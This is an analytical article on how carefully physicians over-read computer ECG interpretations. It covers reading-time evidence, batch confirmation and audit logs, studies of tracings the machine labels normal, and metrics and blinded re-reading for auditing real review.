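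The average doesn't show how the misses were spread. Suppose ten cardiologists share a department's ECGs equally. All ten might look at every tracing and each catch 72% of the false labels, missing the ones with the smallest P waves. Or most might be excellent readers while the others don't look at all. If a careful reader catches 94%, as cardiologists did with their own patients, the correction rate would also be 72% if 77% of the wrong reports were read carefully and the other 23% were signed unread. For a correction rate of 62%, the unread share would be 34%. If careful readers working from a queue catch only 80%, the unread shares would be 10% and about 22%.

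A similar average could also come from a single physician whose care varies, such as a cardiologist who studies the first forty tracings of the afternoon and clicks through the last fifteen. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians at different career stages edited very different shares of reports, so they plausibly also differ in how many errors they catch, but those figures include edits of wording.

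Teaching cardiologists to find small P waves would raise the correction rate if they were looking at every tracing and missing some of the P waves, but it wouldn't help with reports that nobody had looked at. Atrial fibrillation is probably a favourable case, since every physician knows that the label can lead to years of anticoagulant treatment. A tired reader has much less reason to stop at a false "possible inferior infarct" on a routine tracing.

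## Reading time and batch confirmation

A cardiologist who searches a tracing for P waves and misses them takes longer than one who signs the report without reading it, so reading time might distinguish them. The best measurement from ordinary practice is a median of only 6 seconds per tracing.

### Six seconds in practice

For *Collecting Empirical Physician Time Data* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2016), an Urban Institute study for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, observers watched physicians interpret 411 ECGs. Half of the readings took 6 seconds or less, whereas Medicare's fee schedule assumed 5 minutes of physician time for each.

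Reading 100 tracings takes 10 minutes at 6 seconds each and more than 8 hours at 5 minutes each. But the 5-minute figure was an assumption for setting fees, and nobody had shown that a careful reading takes that long, so it doesn't follow that physicians were leaving out nearly five minutes of necessary work per tracing.

Medicare has since cut its time assumptions for nearly 7,000 services by 2.5%. The American Medical Association describes the cut in *What to expect from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* and objects that Medicare based it on no new data. If the cut covers ECG reading and the assumption was still 5 minutes, it removes at most 7.5 seconds, which is longer than the median reading the observers timed.

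Unlike computer records, direct observation can show when a physician turns away to answer a question. But physicians who know that someone is timing them will probably take a little more care, and the physicians in this study had no reason to hurry because the results might affect their fees. Unobserved readings may therefore be even shorter.

The sample is small and may not be typical. The physicians worked at three sites that had volunteered, and 411 readings at 6 seconds each total only about 41 minutes of work. A few fast readers could have supplied many of the readings, much as eight physicians supplied half of the Cedars-Sinai sample.

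A median also doesn't show how long the slow readings take. Suppose a cardiologist spends 6 seconds on each of 60 tracings and a full minute on each of 40 others. The median is 6 seconds, but all 100 tracings take 46 minutes. A split like this is plausible because an unchanged report needs only a look and a click, and physicians at Cedars-Sinai left more than two-thirds of reports unchanged.

Normal tracings probably can't account for all the fast readings, though. At the hospital that Deutsch and colleagues studied, the computer labelled about 40% of triage ECGs "normal" or "otherwise normal". If the three sites had a similar mix, about 60 of every 100 tracings were abnormal, and physicians finished reading at least 10 of those 60 within 6 seconds. Some of these may have been easy, such as a paced rhythm unchanged from the week before.

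*Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) comes from a hospital where a cardiologist or cardiology resident over-reads every ECG from the other departments within 24 hours. It describes this task as time-consuming and a heavy logistical burden. That description doesn't fit a ten-minute job, so either physicians there take much longer than 6 seconds per ECG, or most of the burden is the work around the reading, such as opening records and fitting the queue between other duties.

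### What a reader can see in six seconds

A reader's eyes move over a tracing in jumps, stopping at each point to take in what is there. Researchers call each stop a fixation and record it with an eye tracker. *Understanding Cardiology Practitioners' Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (Tahri Sqalli, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2022) reports that a fixation lasts 150 to 300 milliseconds on average. A reader therefore has time for 20 to 40 fixations in six seconds, or roughly two or three for each of the twelve leads.

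A physician who reads a tracing in 6 seconds has time to glance at every lead, but can make at most about half as many fixations as experienced readers made in an experiment. Tahri Sqalli and colleagues showed ten ECGs to 63 people, from medical students to nine cardiology consultants. The consultants were the most accurate, at about 98%, and needed the fewest fixations, with a median of 6.6 per lead on each ECG.

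The consultants' figure isn't a minimum for safe reading. They had 30 seconds for each ECG and no queue waiting, so they had no reason to stop early. The researchers also chose tracings with a range of abnormalities, whereas a hospital queue contains many normal ones.

Checking the rhythm alone takes up much of the 6 seconds. A ten-second strip at 70 beats a minute contains about twelve beats, and fixating once on each takes about 2 to 4 seconds in total. Ken Grauer similarly advises spending the first three to five seconds on the P waves, which leaves a reader who finishes in 6 seconds one to three seconds for everything else.

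Yet Grauer also thinks experts can be much faster. In *Computerized ECG Interpretations* (2016), he writes that when the computer calls an ECG normal, an experienced reader who agrees may need only 2 or 3 seconds to look it over and sign. He once considered computer interpretations a waste of time but later found that they tripled his speed, especially on tracings with sinus rhythm and little wrong. The 2 or 3 seconds are hard to reconcile with his advice on P waves unless an expert recognises a regular rhythm as a whole, without checking each beat.

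Experts may well read an ECG in a few seconds. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) includes a 2005 study by Augustyniak in which experts took an average of 3.6 seconds and about six points of gaze to read a tracing, while students took 5.7 seconds and about nine points. The experts' eyes also followed more similar paths than the students' did, which suggests that the experts had learned where to look. In other work by Augustyniak, experts took 5.5 seconds and students 6.2. A total reading time of about 6 seconds is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a skilled reader skipped the tracing.

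Another study in the same review found much longer reading times. In 2012, Bond and colleagues tracked a clinical scientist with expert knowledge of ECGs, who spent an average of 39.6 seconds on each, including about 10 seconds on the rhythm strip. Expert reading times in these studies thus differed more than tenfold, probably because the experts had different tasks. Deciding whether a pattern looks right is much quicker than working out a full diagnosis from scratch.

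Even this slow, expert reader spent only 1% of the viewing time on lead aVR, or less than half a second per ECG. An auditor therefore can't use equal attention to all twelve leads as the test of a proper review.

How much a reader can find in a short look also depends on what they are looking for. The review describes an experiment by Alahmadi and colleagues (2019) in which laypeople with minimal training looked for a long QT interval, and their gaze rested on the rhythm strip for about 4 seconds on average. They were checking for a single abnormality, whereas a physician confirming a report has to notice any that are present.

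In one of Grauer's teaching examples, a 78-year-old woman had chest pain, and the computer reported sinus rhythm and a leftward axis on an otherwise normal ECG. Grauer saw two further abnormalities. The QRS complexes in the first two chest leads pointed only downward, which can be a sign of an old infarct. The T waves in the next chest leads were strikingly tall and peaked, which in a patient with chest pain can mean that a major artery is about to close. He thought a reader who had seen the computer's text first could easily overlook the QRS changes. The 2-to-3-second reading is safe only if the reader notices in that time that the tracing needs a longer look.

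He also concedes that practice falls short of the ideal. The physician who reads all the tracings for a hospital service usually has many to read, little time, and often no clinical history, so even an expert will sometimes overlook a finding. He recommends that this physician use the computer's text as a second opinion, which may catch the omission, but only if the program has detected the finding.

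### How much time the machine statements save

Readings may be this short partly because the program has already done some of the work. Three experiments measured how much time its report saves. In the trial by Hillson, Connelly and Liu, forty generalists spent about 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG when they had the computer's report, which implies that their reading time fell from roughly 60 seconds to 45.

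The 22 cardiologists in Brailer and colleagues' study were more like the physicians who sign reports. Across 1,745 timed readings, they were 28% faster with the machine statements. The ECGs were in pairs that were clinically matched but not identical, so the cardiologists could not save time by remembering a tracing they had already read.

*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest time saving. In the study, 892 people read 30 ECGs with a short clinical description and no computer report, then read the same 30 in a new order with the report. They were 52 seconds faster per ECG the second time, and more accurate. Everyone did the computer-assisted readings last, so some of the saving may have come from practice and from recognising the tracings.

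The participants in the 2023 study also differed from confirming physicians. None was a practising cardiologist. The closest were 123 cardiology fellows (14% of the group), and the others included residents, medical students and nurses. The time participants saved per ECG was almost nine times the median reading time in the Urban Institute study, which is possible only because they were slow to begin with.

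| Source | Readers and task | Time per ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare fee schedule, 2016 | Assumed time for an interpretation | 5 minutes |
| Zuckerman and colleagues | Physicians in practice, timed by observers | Median 6 seconds |
| Hillson and colleagues | 40 generalists, with case histories | About 60 seconds without machine statements, 45 with them |
| Brailer and colleagues | 22 cardiologists | 28% less with machine statements |
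| Kashou and colleagues (2023) | 892 health workers and students | 52 seconds less with machine statements |
| Augustyniak, two sets of results | Experts in eye-tracking experiments | 3.6 and 5.5 seconds |
| Bond and colleagues | One ECG expert in an eye-tracking experiment | 39.6 seconds |
| Grauer | Estimate for an expert who agrees that an ECG is normal | 2–3 seconds |

Machine statements can't explain most of the difference in reading time between the experiments and practice. If they save 28% of reading time, a physician who takes 6 seconds with them would take only about 8 seconds without them. The generalists in Hillson's trial took about 45 seconds even with the computer's report. The rest must come from other causes, such as easier tracings, more skilled readers, less writing, or less looking.

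Brailer and colleagues found that the computer's text saved cardiologists the most time on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses. This may be because the program had already written out the findings, such as atrial fibrillation, a conduction fault and an old infarct. Saving cardiologists that writing does no harm to the patient. But they might also look less closely when a report seems complete, which would produce the same pattern in the total time.

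### Whether readers slow down for difficult tracings

Comparing physicians' reading speeds is a poor way to find careless readers. Tahri Sqalli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at an ECG for longer interpreted it less accurately. The likely reason is that weaker readers need more time. They also cite a finding that the time allowed for an ECG had no significant effect on the diagnosis. A department that required at least 20 seconds per tracing, for example, might therefore only delay its best readers.

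Comparing the same physician's times on different tracings is more informative. Suppose two cardiologists each read 100 ECGs, 10 of which the program has misread. The first spends 5 seconds on each of the 90 correct reports and 40 seconds on each of the 10 wrong ones. The second spends 8.5 seconds on every tracing. Both finish in just over 14 minutes. Only the first has responded to what was on the tracings, but the second appears more careful because their median time is higher.

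Reading time is evidence of review only if it changes with the tracing rather than the computer's text. A report with five abnormal statements takes longer to read than "normal ECG", so even a physician who never looks at the leads will spend more time on it. The most useful cases pair harmless-looking text with an abnormal tracing, such as "sinus rhythm" printed over atrial fibrillation. If a physician regularly slows down on these, something other than the text must be causing the delay.

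Typing complicates the comparison because correcting a report takes time. A physician who looks at the tracing for 3 seconds and then spends 25 seconds retyping a disliked phrase seems to have studied the tracing for nearly half a minute. Better measures would be the time before the first edit and the time spent on reports that the physician left unchanged.

Those unedited reports could help explain why over-readers in the two hospital studies missed roughly a third of the program's errors about atrial fibrillation. If they spent 30 seconds on the tracings with missed errors and 6 on the rest, they probably saw that something was odd but decided wrongly, and better training might help. If they spent the usual 6 seconds, they didn't notice the error, perhaps because they looked and saw nothing unusual or because they didn't look.

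The reading time for a single tracing cannot distinguish those two possibilities. But difficult tracings take longer to read, even for an expert, so a physician whose reading time never varies with difficulty over several hundred tracings is unlikely to be examining many of them. Grauer likewise tells experts to take more care over abnormal tracings, and says that he ignores the computer's text when the rhythm is not sinus.

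No published study appears to report reading times from routine practice separately for reports the program got right and those it got wrong. The nearest evidence is Brailer and colleagues' finding that the computer's text reduced reading time more on clear-cut ECGs. This implies that cardiologists with the text kept more of their usual reading time when the diagnoses were few or ambiguous, as one would hope. But an observer was present during the experiment, and an ambiguous ECG is not necessarily one the program misread.

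Laboratory methods can measure effort as well as time. In *Tracing Visual Expertise in ECG Interpretation*, Bortolotti, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had residents and cardiologists wear eye-tracking glasses while they read ECGs from patients with suspected or threatened heart attacks. The glasses recorded how often and how long the eyes stopped, and how far the pupils widened, which can indicate mental effort. Eye-tracking glasses could help distinguish a physician studying a tracing from one who has left it open, but few departments will ask their cardiologists to wear them during routine work.

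### Reading, signing and typing up in batches

Outside the laboratory, an auditor usually has only the times stored by the hospital's computer. These depend heavily on how the department handles its queue. "Reading ECGs in batches" can refer to three different routines, and the time on the report means something different in each.

| Routine | What happens | What the signing times show |
|---|---|---|
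| Batch reading | The physician opens a tracing, signs it and goes on to the next | The longest the physician can have spent on each tracing during that session |
| Batch confirmation | The physician signs several reports with one command | When the physician gave the command |
| Clerical confirmation | The physician marks a paper copy, and staff enter the changes and confirm the report | When a staff member finished the record |

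Batch reading is efficient and is not evidence of carelessness. The interval between two signatures includes typing and waiting for the screen as well as looking at the tracing, so it is an upper limit on the time spent looking. If a cardiologist signs 40 reports in four minutes, the average time spent looking cannot exceed 6 seconds per tracing.

The limit holds only for physicians seeing the tracings for the first time. A primary care physician may read an ECG with the patient in the room, decide on treatment, and then spend one second signing the final report that evening. A one-second sign-off is more worrying from a cardiologist who had not seen the tracing before.

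With batch confirmation, the signing times are the same whether or not the physician opened the tracings first. A careful physician who uses it therefore loses the easiest evidence of having been careful, unless the system also records when each tracing was on the screen.

In clerical confirmation, as in the HealthPartners procedure, a staff member confirms the report in the computer, so the timestamps don't measure the physician's reading time. A run of confirmations 6 seconds apart would show that the staff member worked fast, perhaps through a stack of reports that needed no changes. A long interval might mean only that someone's handwriting was hard to read.

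In one respect, the paper copy can be better evidence than an electronic signature. Grauer recommends that the over-reader tick each accurate machine statement and delete or change the wrong ones. A page marked this way shows that the reader went through the text line by line, even if every statement was right. When staff enter only the changes, a fully ticked page and an unmarked one lead to the same electronic report. A physician can tick every line without looking at the leads, but an auditor studying such a department should still start by asking whether it keeps the paper.

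### What logs and dashboards record

Most hospitals hold more information than appears on the signed report. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires them to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health data. How much an auditor can learn about an ECG from these records depends on the system. Niagara Health's history tab lists saves and signatures, which both come at the end of a reading, so an auditor also needs the time the tracing was opened.

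A logged opening time may not show when the physician started looking at the tracing. A system may fetch the next tracing in advance to spare the physician a wait, and its log might then record the time of fetching. A physician with two screens may have a tracing open on one while looking at the queue on the other. If the system shows machine statements in the worklist, a physician can read them there without displaying the waveform. The auditor has to find out which action produces each log entry, preferably by working through a test record and watching what the system stores.

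Department dashboards can easily mislead managers about reading time. A natural figure to display is turnaround time, from the recording of the ECG to the signature. It matters to patients, but it measures how long the tracing waited and gives almost no information about how long anyone looked at it. A hospital that expects over-reading within 24 hours can meet its target whether a cardiologist spends a minute on each tracing or signs the whole queue unread at the end of the day, though signing them unread will usually produce the better turnaround time.

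A count of reports signed per hour has a similar flaw, because it rewards speed. A fixed fee per report also rewards speed, since it pays the same whether the physician took 6 seconds or 5 minutes. These incentives aren't evidence that any physician neglects the tracings.

No published study appears to have tested whether batch confirmation of ECG reports leads to more missed errors. No one seems to have counted how many hospitals allow it, or how often physicians use it where it is allowed. People suspect it is unsafe because it makes signing reports without looking at them easy.

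A fair test of batch confirmation would take reports that the program got wrong, match them for how hard the error was to see, and compare the share that physicians corrected under each way of signing. Comparing overall error rates would be misleading, because physicians who use batch confirmation sensibly will keep it for tracings that the program calls normal and sign the difficult ones individually. The batches would then contain fewer errors than the individually signed reports, even if nobody had opened the batched tracings.

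## Whether tracings the machine calls normal need review

Physicians are most likely to confirm tracings in batches when the program has labeled them normal, and careless signing is hardest to detect on these tracings. Most of the labels are right, so careful and careless physicians both leave them unchanged, but the program occasionally labels a tracing normal when the patient is having a heart attack.

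Suppose a program calls 1,000 tracings normal, and one of them comes from a patient with a blocked heart artery. A physician who signs all 1,000 without reading them is right 99.9% of the time, and one who examines every tracing and catches the blocked artery is right 100% of the time. The two physicians differ on only one tracing, which even a careful reader might miss.

Agreement with the program can even rank the physician who reads nothing above the careful one. If the careful physician also adds a minor remark, such as "borderline T waves", to 30 of the other reports, their agreement with the program is 96.9%, compared with 100% for the physician who reads nothing. Waiting for a serious miss doesn't help much either. If ten physicians share 5,000 tracings a year that the machine calls normal, each will see a blocked artery that the machine missed about once every two years.

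The rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from a 2019 editorial by Litell, Meyers and Stephen Smith, which Meyers (2023) quotes in *A man in his early 40s with chest pain*. They estimated that about 40 patients a year at their hospital had a blocked artery without clear ST elevation, and guessed that the program would call 5 of those ECGs normal, out of about 5,000 normal labels. They assumed it would never call an ECG with clear ST elevation normal. But in the case Meyers describes, another program measured enough ST elevation to meet the criteria for a STEMI and still printed "normal". The paramedic and the emergency physician read the tracing themselves and sent the patient for an angiogram, which showed a completely blocked artery.

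### The triage studies

Deutsch and colleagues studied ECGs that the computer had labeled normal between June 2018 and October 2021, with a break of about 18 months during the pandemic. An emergency physician looked at each triage tracing immediately, as usual, and a technician then left a copy in a box for the researchers. Of the 2,275 tracings in the sample, 12SL had labeled 1,170 "normal" and 1,105 "otherwise normal", a label it uses for findings such as a slow but regular rhythm. The researchers compared these labels with the cardiologists' final readings and checked each patient's chart for the diagnosis at discharge.

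The cardiologists disagreed with the program on 74 tracings (3.3%) but did not call any of them a STEMI. No patient had a final diagnosis of a heart attack or unstable blood supply to the heart. The paper describes 71 of the 74 disagreements. The cardiologist changed the label to "borderline" or "abnormal" in 61 of these, and only from "normal" to "otherwise normal" in the other 10.

None of the 2,275 tracings labeled normal was a missed STEMI, so the negative predictive value, the share of normal labels that were right about the absence of a STEMI, was 100%. The paper gives a lower confidence limit of 99.6%, which would allow up to 4 missed STEMIs per 1,000 normal labels. The usual exact calculation gives a tighter limit of 99.84%, or 1.6 per 1,000, which still doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

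Many tracings also seem to have been missing from the box. The department saw about 8,000 patients with chest pain a year, and 40% of triage ECGs in general got one of the two normal labels. At that rate, patients with chest pain should have produced about 6,000 such tracings over roughly 23 months of recruitment, but the sample has only about 1,300 from them. If technicians were less likely to print a copy while rushing a very sick patient to a bed, the study would make the program look safer than it was.

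The earlier study by Hughes and colleagues, *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, was much smaller. In 16 weeks, the University of North Carolina recorded 855 triage ECGs, of which the 12SL software labeled 222 normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 13 of those labels. Two emergency physicians reviewed the 13 ECGs, and one of them wanted to change one patient's care to "bed immediately". The negative predictive value was 99% (confidence interval 97% to 99%). If 1 in 1,000 ECGs labeled normal came from a patient with a blocked artery, a sample of 222 would have an 80% chance of containing no such ECGs, and even a sample of 2,275 would have a 10% chance.

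*Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department* (Winters, Dhillon and colleagues, 2022) covers 989 ECGs that the computer called normal. Cardiologists disagreed with the computer on 184 (18.6%), and the researchers judged 60 of those disagreements (6.1% of all the ECGs) potentially important. No patient had cardiac catheterisation, the procedure used to examine and reopen the heart's arteries, within four hours of arrival. Two were treated later. According to a summary by Scott (2022), one received three stents in an old bypass graft and the other had bypass surgery. Winters and colleagues concluded that an immediate reading would not have changed these patients' time in the emergency department.

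The main measure in the study by Winters and colleagues, catheterisation within four hours, has a serious weakness because it misses patients whose blocked artery nobody recognises. McLaren describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG the computer called normal. Physicians missed the signs of a blocked artery, and the patient waited 22 hours for treatment to reopen it. Under that measure, this patient would have counted as evidence that the normal label was safe.

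### The cardiologist's reading as the standard

Most of these studies judge the program by the cardiologist's final reading, which overstates the program's accuracy if the word "normal" influenced that reading. Suppose 60 of 1,000 machine-normal tracings have an important abnormality. If the cardiologist examines every tracing and finds all 60, the program scores 94%. If the cardiologist signs half of them unread and finds only about 30, the score rises to 97%, and if the cardiologist signs them all unread, it rises to 100%.

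Deutsch and colleagues write that their cardiologists were blinded to all aspects of the study. That kept the cardiologists from reading more carefully because they were being studied, but it didn't hide the machine's text, which physicians normally see when they enter a final reading. In Hughes and colleagues' study, the emergency physicians reviewed only the tracings on which the cardiologist had disagreed with the machine, so they couldn't catch an abnormality that the cardiologist had signed as normal.

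Still, cardiologists who see the computer's text don't always agree with it. Those in the study by Winters and colleagues presumably saw it too, and they disagreed more than five times as often as those in Deutsch's study, though both groups were reviewing labels from GE systems. Different patients may explain part of the gap, but the cardiologists probably also differed in how readily they called a small irregularity abnormal.

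*Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) used a more independent standard. Two cardiologists at an English hospital read 302 ECGs without seeing the machine's interpretation or each other's. Of the 153 tracings that the machine called normal, both cardiologists agreed with it on 106 (69.3%), one agreed on 38, and neither agreed on 9. The paper counts a "normal" label as correct if either cardiologist agreed, which gives a negative predictive value of 94.1%.

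The two cardiologists rejected an average of about 18% of the normal labels. But they disagreed with each other on a quarter of these tracings, so many of the rejections reflect uncertainty about what counts as normal. Stanley and colleagues wrote that none of the disputed tracings needed immediate review, though they did not report checking what happened to the patients.

Emergency physicians agreed even less in the pilot study by Tabner and colleagues, which used 40 machine-normal tracings from patients without chest pain. Two emergency physicians read them without knowing the machine's label, the patient's details or the outcome. At least one wanted to change the patient's care in 48% of cases, for example by seeing the patient or looking up old ECGs, but both did in only 13%. Their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tabner and colleagues concluded that immediate review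 should continue. But with so little agreement, many of the changes the physicians wanted may have been unnecessary, and the study had no patient outcomes to check this against.

Hiding the machine's label from the cardiologist doesn't reveal a mistake that both make. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues found that cardiologists agreed with 1,037 of 1,051 normal labels (98.7%). One patient, whose case McLaren quotes from the paper, was a 68-year-old woman with chest pain. The emergency physician had noticed slight ST elevation, and doctors arranged an emergency catheterisation when her blood tests showed damage to the heart muscle. Her final diagnosis was a STEMI, but a blinded cardiologist had read the ECG as normal, so the program was right by that standard. The researchers called the diagnosis contentious because the tracing did not meet the formal STEMI criteria.

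Judging by the patient's outcome, as McLaren and Stephen Smith prefer, would have caught this case, but the outcome alone can't show whether a physician misread the tracing. Some patients with heart attacks have ECGs that look normal to any reader, and a reader who already knows about the blocked artery may find signs that would have been too faint to act on at the time.

| Study | Normal labels | Disagreements | Did readers see the machine's label? | Did researchers check patient outcomes? |
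|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | Cardiologists probably did | No |
| Tabner and colleagues | 40 | 19 (48%) in which at least one physician wanted a change in care | No | No |
| Winters and colleagues | 989 | 184 (18.6%) | Probably | Yes, from charts |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 74 (3.3%) | Probably | Yes, until discharge |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 (1.3%) by cardiologists | Unclear, though the paper calls the cardiologist blinded | When physicians disagreed with the label |
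| Stanley and colleagues | 153 | 47 (30.7%) by at least one cardiologist | No | No |

### Blocked arteries behind a normal label

McLaren, Smith and two colleagues looked back at the first ECGs of patients who had needed treatment for a heart attack. McLaren (2023) summarises the results in *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG*. At two emergency departments over seven years, 394 patients sent for emergency catheterisation had an artery that needed treatment. The computer had labelled the first ECG normal or otherwise normal in 16 of them (4.1%), or about one patient per department per year. The true number was probably higher, because the review left out patients whom doctors had admitted with a less urgent diagnosis.

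Emergency physicians recognised 6 of the 16 patients from the start. Those 6 reached catheterisation after 80 minutes on average, compared with 238 minutes for the others. An early reading probably saved time, but those 6 may also have had clearer ECGs or worse symptoms.

In one case, the program and the over-reading cardiologist both wrongly called a patient's first ECG normal, then did the same with another ECG an hour later, although it had changed further. A blood test and continuing pain led doctors to order an angiogram, which showed a completely blocked artery. An auditor who checked only whether the cardiologist agreed with the program would count both reports as correct.

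Smith has collected many such cases on his blog. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025) ran 42 such cases, mostly from the blog, through a neural network. It recognised a blocked artery on the first ECG in 34 (81%), so many of these tracings contained signs that the conventional programs had missed. But the study included only cases in which Smith, a co-author, had recognised the signs himself, and it couldn't measure how often the network raises false alarms. Another co-author worked for the network's maker. Physicians outside Smith's group have also reported heart attacks in which the computer called the ECG normal, including Herzog and Scavelli (2024) in *Obstructive myocardial infarction with normal automated ECG interpretation*.

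Holmes, Winters and Bing (2022, *In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG”*) replied to critics of the 989-patient study. They pointed out that their original paper listed every patient who had catheterisation after a normal label, so readers could judge those cases. They conceded that the evidence for a decision was limited, but argued that large cohort studies were the best available and supported not interrupting physicians immediately. That argument is a fair reply to individual blog cases, which can't show how common the misses are, but it doesn't address the objection that the cohorts were too small to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000.

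### Whether someone must look within minutes

The two sides disagree mainly about how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one miss, and less about how many misses there are. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues recorded a relevant change in emergency care for 3 of their 1,051 patients, or about 1 in 350. Two went for urgent catheterisation, and the third went to the resuscitation area and had an angiogram the next day. This rate is nearly three times the critics' estimate of hidden blocked arteries, yet the team considers it very low.

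If 1 in 1,000 tracings the machine calls normal comes from a patient with a blocked artery, and physicians recognise 6 in 16 of those cases, they must read about 2,700 machine-normal tracings to catch one early. Holmes and colleagues cite a finding that handing an emergency physician a triage ECG interrupts another medical task 74% of the time, so reading 2,700 would cause about 2,000 interruptions. Meyers would accept a "really, really high" number to find one such case. None of these studies appears to have counted the errors that the interruptions caused, so nobody can say whether requiring this review harms fewer patients than not requiring it.

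A department could reduce the interruptions by asking for an immediate reading only when the patient has chest pain. In Deutsch's sample, 42% of the patients had their ECG for another reason. But Meyers lists patients with fainting, heartburn and shoulder muscle pain, so this rule would miss some blocked arteries.

The risk also depends on how long the tracing goes unreviewed. Deutsch and colleagues propose waiting until a physician sees the patient, which could take ten minutes on a quiet morning and several hours on a crowded evening. In a case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, staff did not show a physician an ECG that the machine had called normal, and the patient's heart stopped while she was still in triage. She had a completely blocked artery, and a cardiologist signing the report later that day could not have prevented the arrest. She survived without brain damage.

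### Whether anyone must look at all

A later reading can still catch less urgent problems. Three of the 60 potentially important disagreements in the study by Winters and colleagues were long QT intervals, which could affect what drugs the patient can safely take. Most of the others were changes in the ST segment or T wave, which might lead a physician to arrange follow-up.

*Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* (Corabian, 2002) reviewed the evidence for healthy adults having a routine check-up. The best programs seemed about as accurate as people at recognising a normal ECG, but the review found no conclusive evidence that a program could replace a skilled reader. Blocked arteries should be much rarer in this group than among emergency department patients, so measuring the risk would take an even larger study.

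The English hospital nevertheless adopted a rule that clinicians did not have to review ECGs the machine called normal. Stanley and colleagues call this "de-prioritization", but they don't mention anyone reading these ECGs later. After the change, the average time from ECG to arrival in the same-day care unit fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4. Something else probably caused most of the fall, because skipping a short reading can hardly save more than six hours per patient, and the comparison covered only five days before the change and five days after.

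The triage studies can't justify dropping the later reading, because most of them rely on it to judge the program.

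## Measurements that could separate real review from routine signing

Few hospitals have an independent way to tell which machine statements were wrong, so they tend to rely on figures they can extract from the archive. Most of these figures have more than one possible explanation.

| Signal | If the physician reviews the tracings | If the physician signs without looking | What else could produce it |
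|---|---|---|---|
| Overall revision rate | Close to the program's error rate, plus some rewording | Close to zero | An accurate program, a house rule on wording, a change of staff |
| Type of edit | Additions as well as deletions, and rhythms changed in both directions | Few edits, mostly deletions of the same phrases | Settings that suppress weak statements, additions copied from the printed measurements |
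| Correction rate on known errors | High, but below 100% | Close to zero | Difficult tracings, weak ECG skills, a reader who has noticed the test |
| Needless-edit rate | Low | Zero, or the same as the correction rate if the physician edits by habit | Strong views on wording, mistakes by the experts who set the standard |
| Median time per tracing | Long enough to look at the leads | A second or two | Skill, easy tracings, typing, a tracing left open |
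| Change of time with difficulty | Longer on difficult tracings, even under harmless-looking text | Much the same on every tracing | Longer reports, typing, interruptions |
| Signing pattern | Separate signatures, each after the tracing was open | Many signatures at once on unopened tracings | Batch confirmation after a proper reading, staff who confirm for the physician |

The needless-edit rate is useful only alongside the correction rate, because a physician who signs everything unread never makes a needless edit. Subtracting the needless-edit rate from the correction rate gives a simple score. A physician who corrects every wrong report and leaves every correct one alone scores 100 points. One who signs everything unread scores zero, as does one who changes a fifth of all reports whether or not they are right. If a physician who scores 88 starts reading a random half of the queue and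 signing the rest unread, the score falls to 44.

The over-readers in Smith's sample corrected 62% of the program's errors and changed 3% of its correct readings, so they would score 59, the difference between the two rates. Novotny and colleagues published data that allow a similar calculation. Their cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of correct proposals and 30.7% of wrong ones, a gap of 59 points. The other fellows accepted 87.5% and 42.3%, a gap of 45 points. The two 59s match by coincidence, since rejecting a wrong proposal is not the same as correcting it.

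Time spent looking at an ECG is a weaker sign of real review, even when measured with an eye tracker. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) had 23 German physicians diagnose ECGs without help, with the relevant segments marked, or with a written diagnosis that was always correct. Compared with no help, marking the segments raised the share of viewing time spent on them from 31% to 50%, but accuracy rose only from 56% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The written diagnosis raised accuracy to 80%, while the viewing share stayed about the same, at 32%. Physicians who looked longer at the relevant segments were not more accurate in any of the three conditions, so a physician can evidently look at an abnormality without recognising it.

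Auditors who use computer logs should first check them against an observer's timings. Tai-Seale, Olson and colleagues (2017), in *Electronic Health Record Logs Indicate That Physicians Split Time Evenly*, analysed 31 million blocks of time from 471 primary care physicians. A block ended when the physician switched to another patient or workstation. Logged visits averaged 15 minutes, two minutes shorter than observers' timings and three minutes shorter than audio recordings, partly because physicians talk to patients before they log in. That error wouldn't arise in an ECG queue, but others would, and even a three-second error matters when the median reading takes six seconds.

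### Blinded re-reading

In blinded re-reading, an auditor draws a random sample of signed reports, including those that physicians left unchanged. The auditor removes the machine's text, the signed text and the patient's name from each tracing. Two experts read every tracing independently, and a third settles their disagreements. The auditor then compares the experts' reading with the machine's original statements, using a definition of "wrong" that the department agreed on beforehand, and looks up what the confirming physician did with each wrong report and each correct one.

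Auditing signed reports, including those in which the physician agreed with the computer, closes a gap in the New York study of rhythm statements, in which a second cardiologist reviewed only the disagreements with the computer. The audit also can't affect how physicians reviewed these reports, because they signed them before it was announced.

The main weakness is that experts make mistakes and disagree with each other. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which cardiologists' median accuracy on ECGs was 74.9%. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians' first interpretations agreed on only 71% of tracings. For some findings, the auditor needs a particular kind of specialist. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* describes a test in which 96% of QT experts, but fewer than 42%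 of cardiologists, correctly sorted two normal and two long QT intervals. A panel of general cardiologists would therefore be a poor standard for "prolonged QT interval", the term that physicians at Cedars-Sinai added most often.

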